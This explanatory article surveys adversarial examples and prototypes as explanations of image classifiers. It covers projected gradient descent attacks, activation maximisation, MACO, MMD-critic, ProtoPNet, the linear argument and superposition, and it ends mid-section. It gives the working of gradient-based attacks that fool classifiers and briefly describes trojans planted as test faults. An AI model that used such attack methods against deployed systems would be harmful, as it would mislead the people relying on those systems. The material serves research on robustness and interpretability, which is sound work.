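# Whether adversarial examples and prototypes can explain neural networks to people

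## What adversarial examples, prototypes and explanations are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or an answer chosen in advance. A prototype is an input meant to show what a model takes a class of things, such as goldfish, to be. Researchers study adversarial examples mainly as a security problem and prototypes mainly as a means of explanation, yet the same calculation can produce both. The adversarial change usually looks like faint noise, while the prototype often has recognizable features such as fur, feathers or the mesh of a net. Whether people can learn from either how the model behaves is a separate question, and most of the research on it concerns image classifiers.

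### Classifiers, logits and gradients

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network, which is a chain of simple arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in these operations, called weights, are set by training on labelled images. The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. The network returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so a class whose logit is two points higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability.

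Once training has fixed a network's weights, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels shows how the logit would respond to a small change in the image. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the logit rises as that value increases, and one backward pass through the network calculates every entry. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which studied a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, points out that near any given image the logit behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient's entries as the multipliers. Changing the pixels with the largest gradients therefore moves the logit most for a given amount of change. The approximation breaks down further from the image, so a search that follows gradients usually takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after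 each one.

### How an attack works

The term "adversarial example" comes from Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose original attack was targeted, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) uses "targeted" for attacks that aim at one specific incorrect label and "untargeted" for attacks that succeed with any incorrect label.

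The change added to the image is called the perturbation, and its maximum permitted size is the budget, written ε. Usually ε limits how much any single pixel value may change, so the permitted images fill a small box around the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, with an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The limit stands in for human perception. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to identify images that look alike and left fuller measures of similarity to future research.

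Their attack, projected gradient descent, runs as follows.

1. Start at the photograph, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of a given label falls.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount α, following the sign of its gradient. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the label that the attacker wants.
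4. Pull any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the box, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, one untargeted step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

where y is the true label, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π the pulling back into the box. For a targeted attack, the wanted label replaces y and a minus replaces the plus. A single step of full size ε gives the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

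The search is surprisingly dependable. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on their experiments, they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better, but they did not prove it.

The same search can also go inside the training of a model. In adversarial training, projected gradient descent finds a damaging perturbation for each training image under the current weights, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their correct labels attached. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

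min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, and the average runs over the training data. The product is a robust model, one whose answer small perturbations rarely change. "Rarely" is relative. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Nor does the training promise anything about perturbations larger than the budget.

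### The same logit, two searches

Take away the photograph that an attack has to stay near, and the search for a high logit becomes a way of making prototypes. Changing an input step by step so that a chosen neuron or logit rises is activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and looked for the image I with the highest value of

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

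where S_c is the logit of class c and the subtracted term, whose strength λ sets, penalises extreme pixel values. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, started from random pixels and penalised large differences between neighbouring ones. Such penalties are regularisers, restrictions that keep the image smooth, stable or natural-looking. Without any, Tagade and Rumbelow warn, the search ends in an adversarial image with no features representative of the class.

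A targeted attack and a generated prototype both raise the logit of a chosen class by following gradients, but their objectives differ slightly. An attack must raise the target's logit above the others, which it can do partly by lowering the others. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack, as described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), searches for the smallest change that makes the target's logit the highest. To generate prototypes, Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise only the class's own logit. When they maximised the probability instead, which also rises as the other logits fall, the class was harder to make out in the images.

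| | Targeted adversarial example | Generated prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular photograph | Random pixels or a blank image |
| Constraint | Stay within ε of the photograph | Stay smooth, stable or natural-looking |
| Purpose | Make the model give a chosen label | Show features typical of the class as the model has learned it |
| Test of success | The model gives the chosen label and people notice little or no change | The logit is high and people learn something true about the model |

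Most of the difficulty is in the bottom right-hand cell. A computer can instantly check whether an attack has worked, but a prototype must have a high logit and also meet a second requirement that depends on people.

The constraint matters a great deal in searches that mix the two columns, starting from a photograph but aiming to explain. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that in earlier searches of this kind on ordinary, non-robust models, a loose constraint let unnatural shapes spread across the whole image, while a tight one left the image visibly unchanged, as in a classic attack. The paper considers neither result a useful explanation and proposes a method meant to find settings in between.

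### What a prototype is for

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rumbelow and Watkins illustrate what a prototype could do. Suppose a developer has trained a goldfish detector and generates its goldfish prototype. If the image shows scales and fins, as it did for VGG, the real network in their example, the detector has learned something about goldfish. If it shows only water, the detector has learned to recognise the usual surroundings of goldfish in photographs. It would then label pictures of water as goldfish, and the developer should collect more training data. A test set would not expose this fault if every goldfish in it were in water and no other picture contained water.

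The water case is hypothetical, and its reasoning relies on the prototype more heavily than it may seem. One image with a high logit shows that water is enough to raise the score, but not that fins would fail to raise it, since very different images can raise the same logit. The image also depends partly on the regulariser, and a penalty on fine detail might well suppress scales and leave a smooth blue surface.

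The word "prototype" has three meanings in this literature. A generated prototype is an input built by optimisation, like the goldfish image. A selected prototype is a real example taken from the data to represent a class or what a model has learned about it; *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) describes it as a record similar to the one being classified. A part-prototype network is a classifier that compares patches of an image with stored patches from training images and combines the similarity scores into its answer. The first two kinds of prototype are used to explain a finished model from outside, whereas a part-prototype network uses its prototypes to make every decision. Newer methods make these distinctions less clear. *ProDG* (2026), for example, generates synthetic prototypes from the weights of a finished network, for use when the data is unavailable.

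### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Intelligibility is how well a person can understand the explanation and draw correct conclusions from it. An explanation needs both, because either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone predict the model's next mistake, while a stock photo of a goldfish is easy to understand but contains no information about any particular network.

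A counterfactual explanation is a statement or image showing what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. Taken literally, a targeted adversarial example is a counterfactual explanation, because it accurately shows that adding a particular perturbation changes the model's answer. But a person who looks at the perturbation usually cannot tell what in it made the difference, or which other images would have the same effect.

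Prototypes carry the opposite risk, that a person who takes them at face value will form a clear but wrong idea of the network. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a bird classifier with a stored patch that a person might think represents webbed feet. Its similarity score depended on hue, so the patch matched red feet. Another patch that seemed to show a red eye matched dark and light stripes around an eye. *This looks like what?* (2025) explains the general cause. A part-prototype network measures similarity between its internal representations of the patches, and the score alone does not show whether colour or shape produced it. Confirmation bias adds to the problem, since people readily accept an explanation that makes sense to them.

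Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, want findings that are reliable, are easy to understand, and cover as much of the variation in the model's output as possible. They say that coverage is hard to measure for prototypes. It is also likely to be low when each class is represented by a single picture.

In forward simulation, people study an explanation and then predict what the model will do on new inputs. This tests faithfulness and intelligibility together. Tagade and Rumbelow made an informal prediction like this from two prototypes of ResNet-18, a widely used classifier. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while the one for "mortarboard" contained only a weak trace of one, so they predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was in the picture. They were right: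 accuracy was 92.3% on mortarboards without a face and 70.5% on mortarboards with one. But it is hard to know how much the prototypes helped, because people in mortarboards usually wear gowns, and someone who hadn't seen the prototypes might have made the same prediction. A proper test therefore needs a comparison group that makes predictions without the explanation. It also needs inputs that the model gets wrong, because people can predict its correct answers simply by naming the object.

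### Kinds of evidence

Most studies examine only one step between the model's computation and a person's correct prediction, and few test them all. Mathematical theory can explain why adversarial changes look like noise, but only in the simplified models that the proofs cover. In dataset experiments, researchers train a new network on adversarial images to test whether the changes contain patterns that help predict labels in ordinary data (non-robust features). A positive result would show that the changes carry information, though perhaps in a form only networks can use. In image experiments, researchers try to make the changes readable, for instance by attacking robust models. In perception experiments, they measure what people see in adversarial images when they have to choose a label.

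User studies of prototypes come closest to forward simulation, and the strength of their evidence depends on the comparison group. Stress tests examine faithfulness directly, without human participants. One such test measures path similarity, which is how closely a prototype's activations in each layer match those of natural images of the class. Another alters a network so that its prototypes change while its behaviour stays the same.

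Fault-finding tests have the advantage that the right answer is known. Experimenters plant a trojan, a deliberate fault that makes the network give a known wrong answer when it meets a known trigger, and check whether an explanation helps people find it. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), 100 people looked at the images that each method produced and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Success on such a test shows that a method can expose a planted fault, but faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find. Language models add another obstacle, because text consists of separate units (tokens) that can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, and search methods have to work around that.

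## How prototypes are generated, selected and learned

Whether researchers generate a prototype, select it from data or have a network learn it determines what a viewer sees and what stays hidden.

### Plain activation maximisation

Activation maximisation began as a way to find out what a unit deep inside a network responds to. A researcher could already look up the real images that activate a unit most. But Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that it is unclear how many such images to keep or how to combine them, and hard to tell which part of each image matters. They searched among all possible inputs instead, for

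x* = the x with the highest h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of that quantity over the dataset. Without the constraint the search might never end. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies the sum by ten.

Early activation maximization started from random pixels, took a step along the gradient of the activation, rescaled the image to size ρ, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. The basic step has not changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, a 2025 paper, writes it as x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where x is the image, h is the activation, and η sets the size of the step.

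Early results were encouraging. Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of photographs (12 by 12). For a given unit, searches from nine random starting points mostly ended in roughly the same pattern, and that pattern activated the unit much more than it activated other units.

This kind of search worked less well on large classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues penalised extreme pixel values and obtained images with some recognisable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but did not report how confidently the network classified them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the search, maximising the class probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Regularisation made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the probability.

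Nguyen and colleagues call such inputs fooling images, and they also made them without gradients. Their evolutionary search mutates images at random and keeps any mutant that raises the probability of some class. When each pixel mutated independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds on AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes, only 45 classes had an image with a probability above 99%, and the median probability was 21.59%. A second version drew each image with a small formula that tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural images.

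Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, and not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The region of image space that the classifier assigns to starfish may therefore be far larger than the region that real starfish photographs occupy, and an unconstrained search usually ends outside the region of real photographs.

The images still had some features of their intended classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. People would not have guessed the class from the image, but once they knew it, they could often see why the network gave that answer. This is a problem for prototypes because people normally see them with the class name attached. A viewer who finds orange and blue in a picture labelled "starfish" may think the network has learned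 more about starfish than it has.

A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave about 64% of the images the same top label. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, only 17% to 21% of the images kept their top label. So the images contained some patterns that many networks learn from the same photographs and some that were specific to one network.

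### Making the search produce readable images

Most remedies supply a rough substitute for the missing p(x). In the general form

x* = the x with the highest S_c(x) − λR(x)

As before, S_c is the class's logit and λ is the strength of the penalty, but R can now be any measure that increases as the image becomes less natural. Nobody can write a perfect formula for R, so researchers use approximations.

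The simplest stand-in is smoothness. Total variation, a penalty of the kind that Tagade and Rumbelow used in Prototype Generation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example as

R(x) = Σ [ (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² ]

where i and j are the row and column of a pixel. Static has large differences everywhere and so pays a high price. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. But the edge of a fin is also a large difference between neighbours, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, warn that these methods discourage real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but preserves the borders between them, helps a little. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and obtained clearer images than earlier versions of the search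 had.

Random shifts and rotations work on a different weakness of noise, which is that its effect depends on exact positions. Before each step, the program moves, turns or rescales the image slightly, so the search now maximises the average logit over many small transformations. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in place loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, whereas an eye is still an eye. Olah and colleagues used the following sequence at each of 2,560 steps:

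1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by up to 5% in either direction.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

They combined this with a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the broad shapes to fine ones that carry texture and noise, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the waves:

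x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, one for each wave, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. The fixed weights w are larger for coarse waves, so the same change in z alters broad shapes more than fine texture, and the search fills in shapes first. Unlike a penalty, the new coordinates don't change any image's score, and the search can still reach every image, so the best image stays the same.

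Olah and colleagues are unsure whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Their images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. But with all other regularisers turned off, the change of coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

Part of the noise comes from the network's structure. Many layers shrink their input by skipping positions or pooling neighbours, and each of these layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient during backpropagation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, found that plain activation maximisation gave clear images for early layers without the full set of regularisers. This fits the explanation, because the gradient for early layers passes through few of these shrinking operations.

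The depth of current classifiers is also where the 2017 recipe breaks down. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found far more fine-wave energy in the results than natural images contain. Extra transformations did not help. Their own method, MACO, fixes the amount of each wave in advance. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues set all the magnitudes to their averages over natural photographs and let the search change only the phases:

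x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}), with r fixed and φ free

MACO adjusts only the phase of an image's frequencies and keeps their magnitude fixed, a choice based on experiments in which human recognition depended more on phase than on magnitude. Because the search cannot add high-frequency energy, MACO needs no penalty and only two random changes per step, added noise and a crop.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods by feeding the images to six other classifiers and counting how often these gave the intended class. For prototypes of a ResNetV2 network, the rates were 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier method. MACO's images were also closer to natural images of the class by two statistical measures, and they helped people in a user study, whereas the Fourier images did not. The test on other classifiers needs some caution, because a prototype that accurately showed a peculiarity of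 one network would fail on networks that lack it.

Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. When they removed the crops and the noise, the logit rose from about 5 to 11.7 while the images became less natural, so the most plausible image was not the one the network scored highest. MACO's fixed magnitudes may also prevent a prototype from showing a pattern the network relies on if that pattern is outside the normal range of natural images, such as very fine texture.

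### Image generators as priors

A stronger remedy restricts the search to images that a second network, the generator G, can produce. G turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic picture. The search adjusts z to maximize the class score S_c(G(z)), using gradients backpropagated through the classifier and then the generator. This removes the static because the generator seldom produces it.

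Prototypes made with a generator are the most photorealistic and the hardest to interpret. If a goldfish prototype has an eye, the classifier may respond to eyes, or the generator may just draw fish with eyes. Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both object that viewers cannot separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's by looking at the picture alone.

Recent methods use diffusion models, which are best known for turning text into pictures. In *DEXTER* (2025), the search adjusts a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, Stable Diffusion draws a picture from them, and the classifier under study processes the picture. The gradient of the chosen neuron's activation is used to change the prompt, while the weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. A prompt is easier to read than a list of numbers, but a short text cannot specify everything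 in an image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises prompt-based methods for this loss of information, which it describes as worse for units inside the network, and hand-made regularisers for adding their own biases. Its alternative, EnergyDPS, is meant to avoid losing that information.

Whatever the method, the viewer usually gets one image with an extremely high score. It doesn't show the other kinds of input that would score well, or the ordinary inputs that score moderately. In an example from Olah and colleagues, the optimised image for one GoogLeNet neuron showed eyes and the downward curve of a dog's head, so a viewer might think the neuron detects dog heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes and one curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs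 broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce irrelevant details.

### Selecting prototypes from data

Stronger regularisation makes a generated prototype look more like a real photograph, and the extreme case is to pick a photograph from the dataset. The simplest selection method ranks photographs by their score on the logit or neuron of interest and shows the top few. These are real inputs with known scores, and a researcher can also pick examples from the middle and bottom of the range. However, features occur together in photographs. If all the top images show both a dog and a lawn, a researcher cannot tell from the ranking which of them raised the score.

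A more systematic approach looks for a small set of examples that together resemble the whole dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, proposed an algorithm for this called MMD-critic. It needs a similarity function k(x, y), typically exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart; γ sets how fast. The algorithm then minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the n examples in the data and the m prototypes:

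MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(data, data) − (2/nm) Σ k(data, prototypes) + (1/m²) Σ k(prototypes, prototypes)

Each sum runs over all pairs of the kind in its brackets. The first term does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the last penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the selection is greedy. Starting from an empty set, the algorithm tries each remaining example, adds the one that improves the objective most, and repeats until it has m prototypes. For similarity functions that meet certain conditions, the selected set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value.

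Suppose a dataset has eight near-identical photographs of goldfish in water and two of goldfish in a hand. Similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. With one water photograph as the only prototype, the MMD² is 0.08. Adding a hand photograph would raise it to 0.18, because half the prototypes would then represent a fifth of the data, so the second prototype is another water photograph. The third is a hand photograph, which lowers the MMD² to about 0.04. A viewer who asked for only two prototypes would not learn that the dataset contains hand photographs.

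Criticisms address this problem. After choosing the prototypes, MMD-critic calculates for each example x

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

With the two water prototypes, f is 0.2 for the hand photographs, which the prototypes under-represent, and −0.2 for the water photographs, which they over-represent. The algorithm again selects greedily, choosing examples where f is far from zero as criticisms, and an extra term keeps the criticisms different from one another. The viewer then sees the prototypes next to examples they represent badly.

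This calculation doesn't need a classifier. If k compares raw pixels and the groups come from human labels, the prototypes describe the data, and replacing the classifier would not change them. In their survey, Blandfort and colleagues similarly distinguish prototypes, which they list as characteristic inputs of a model, from selected examples, which they list as a way to compress data. The selection starts to describe a model when the calculation uses that model. For example, k can compare the network's internal activations, or the algorithm can choose only among images that the network labels as goldfish. Even then, the viewer sees which images the network groups together but has to guess what they have in common for the network.

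### Li and colleagues' autoencoder network

A network can also learn prototypes during training and use them to classify. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) designed such a network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* because they were dissatisfied with activation maximisation. Its regularised images reflect both what the network computes and a preference the researcher added.

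Their network contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image and a decoder network reconstructs it. A handwritten digit from MNIST goes through it as follows.

1. The encoder's four layers reduce the 784 pixels to a code of 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1.
2. The prototype layer stores 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers, and calculates the squared distance from the code to each.
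3. For each of the ten digits, the next layer computes a weighted sum of the 15 distances.
4. Softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities.

With one prototype per class and fixed weights of −1, the network would choose the class of the nearest prototype. In Li and colleagues' network, the weights are learned during training, so every prototype can raise or lower the score of every digit.

Training minimises four terms together:

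L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error and R is the decoder's reconstruction error. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and minimizing it keeps prototypes close to real digits. R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, and minimizing it keeps every digit close to at least one prototype. The three λs were each 0.05. The network classified 99.22% of the test images correctly.

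The decoder turns a prototype's 40 numbers into a picture that a person can look at. The person can also see the exact distances and weights that produced the answer, so Li and colleagues describe the explanations as loyal to the network's computation. That is true of the distances but less certain for the picture, because the decoder learns to reconstruct images and takes no part in classifying a digit. A detail in its picture may have little influence on the distance. The encoder, which determines what counts as close, remains as opaque as any other network.

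### ProtoPNet

Whole-image prototypes suit centred digits better than photographs of birds, where the head may be anywhere in the frame. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), compares parts of images instead. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describes its stages.

A standard image network without its final layer first turns the photograph into a grid, commonly 7 by 7, with a list of D numbers at each position. Each list is the embedding of one patch, and each prototype is a list of the same length that belongs to one class. For every patch and every prototype, the network calculates the distance d between the two lists and converts it into a similarity:

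s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the ε that limits the size of an adversarial perturbation. If ε is 0.0001, s is about 0.7 at d² = 1, 4.6 at d² = 0.01 and 9.2 at d² = 0, a perfect match. The score therefore rises steeply only for very close matches. Hoffmann and colleagues regard values of 4 or more as very high in practice.

The network then keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever in the photograph it occurs. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these maxima. In Chen and colleagues' design, a prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, and a late stage of training adjusts these weights.

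Until this point, a prototype is only a list of numbers, and there is no decoder to turn it into an image. Near the end of training, the program therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of the prototype's class. After this step, called projection, each prototype is exactly the embedding of a real patch, which a person can look at. Li and colleagues' R₁ only encourages prototypes to be near real examples.

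The viewer sees a series of comparisons, each matching a region of the photograph to a patch of a training image, with a similarity score and a weight. The display doesn't show which property of the patch produced the match. Its rectangles can also mislead about location, because the layers before the grid mix neighbouring positions, so an embedding may depend on pixels well outside its rectangle.

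Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species after applying heavy JPEG compression to the images of 100 species, chosen at random. Compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. In the examples they show, a compressed test photograph matched its prototype strongly, but the similarity fell sharply for the uncompressed original. The traces evidently helped the network recognise the species, but the display showed only matching bird parts. In another experiment, a small perturbation moved the best match for a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach, while the predicted species stayed correct.

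Later designs mostly change how the network arranges or compares its prototypes. ProtoTree (2021) places them in a decision tree, so that a person follows one path of matches instead of adding up a long list. ProtoPool (2022) lets classes share prototypes, so the network needs fewer of them. Deformable ProtoPNet (2022) splits a prototype into smaller parts that can shift as a bird changes its pose. PIP-Net (2023) is trained to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch. This should make its matches less sensitive to details such as a slight change of colour, but only for the kinds of change that the designers included in training.

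## Theory of why adversarial changes look like noise

An unregularised search for a high logit usually produces something like static. This can still be a success, because static can raise a logit far more than a recognisable pattern of the same contrast. One explanation for this requires only multiplication and addition. A newer one concerns how networks store information, and the evidence for it is mixed.

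### The linear argument

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a very simple classifier, which multiplies each of its n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w · η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then

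w · η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so it stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total effect grows with n. Changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel, and its typical effect grows only with the square root of n.

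For a linear classifier under this limit, the most damaging perturbation is provably the sign pattern of the weights, so it looks like noise whenever that pattern does. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They judged that a person would not readily connect the perturbation with 3s or 7s.

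### A worked example

A made-up classifier shows how a visible pattern and a noise-like one can have opposing effects on a score. It classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels by whether the left half is brighter than the right. Each pixel's value is its difference in brightness from mid-grey, so a plain mid-grey image scores 0. A positive score means the left half is brighter.

Each of the 10,000 weights is the sum of two parts. One part is +0.01 or −0.01 in a random-looking pattern, with as many pluses as minuses in each half. The other is +0.001 everywhere in the left half and −0.001 in the right.

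An image whose left half is 0.15 above mid-grey and whose right half is 0.15 below gets a score of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.15 = 1.5, because the random-looking parts of the weights cancel out and only the faint parts contribute. The table compares three ways of changing every pixel by 0.02.

| Direction of the change | Effect on the score | Change per pixel that would bring the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|
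| Against the sign of each weight | −2.0 | 0.015 |
| Random | about 0.02 either way | about 1.5, more than the range from black to white |
| Against the half-and-half pattern | −0.2 | 0.15 |

Changing each pixel against the sign of its weight lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5, which reverses the decision. The perturbation looks like faint static because the larger, random-looking part of each weight determines its sign. A perturbation in the half-and-half pattern must change each pixel ten times as much to have the same effect. That makes both halves the same grey, so it is reasonable for the classifier's answer to change.

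The appearance of this classifier's prototype depends on the regulariser. If the regulariser only penalises extreme pixel values, the prototype is proportional to the weights, so its static is ten times as strong as the difference between its halves.

A smoothness penalty reverses this. About half of the 19,800 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ in the static, but only the 100 pairs along the middle line differ in the half-and-half pattern. At equal strength, the penalty is therefore about a hundred times as large for the static. The mixture of the two patterns with the highest penalised score shows the halves about ten times as strongly as the static. A viewer would see a bright left half and a dark right half, which correctly describes the classifier's task but hides the pattern the classifier is most sensitive to.

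The large number of pixels explains why the attack is so much stronger than random noise, but not why it is stronger than the visible pattern. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the attack would move the score by 8.0 and random noise by only about 0.04. But the image itself would score 6.0, so reversing the decision would still take a change of 0.015 per pixel. The attack is stronger than the visible pattern only because the static has larger weights.

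A real classifier could acquire such weights in at least two ways. Gradient training changes a linear classifier's weights only along patterns that occur in the training images, so a pattern that occurs in none of them can remain from the random starting weights. A noise-like pattern may also help predict labels in ordinary data, which would make it a non-robust feature.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

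Deep networks consist mostly of linear operations because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear classifiers to work on deep networks too. At an ε of 0.25, a single gradient step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. As they increased ε along the attack direction, each logit changed almost linearly, with a few bends, and the network gave wrong answers over long continuous ranges of ε rather than in isolated pockets.

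A radial basis function network, which is much less linear and responds strongly only near stored points, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

The argument could also explain why one adversarial image often fools several models. If models trained on the same data learn similar weights, a perturbation that matches one model's weights will also match the others'. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network.

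*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its assumption that networks are linear around an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula within a small region of images and another in the next. The straight line from a photograph to its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption is false.

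The network therefore cannot be treated as one linear function between the two images. The number of regions is weaker evidence against the idea that many small effects add up, because it does not measure how much the slope changes between neighbouring regions, and that change may be small.

### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason why a trained network would respond to patterns unrelated to its task, which neither the formula nor the made-up classifier explains. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. If these directions all had to be perpendicular,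 a layer could store only as many features as it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Features then interfere, so activating one slightly activates others.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small models that compress a list of features x and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W maps the features into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ maps them back, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each was absent 90% of the time, the model stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

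In an exact pentagon, the strengths with which the five features affect the reading of the first one are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

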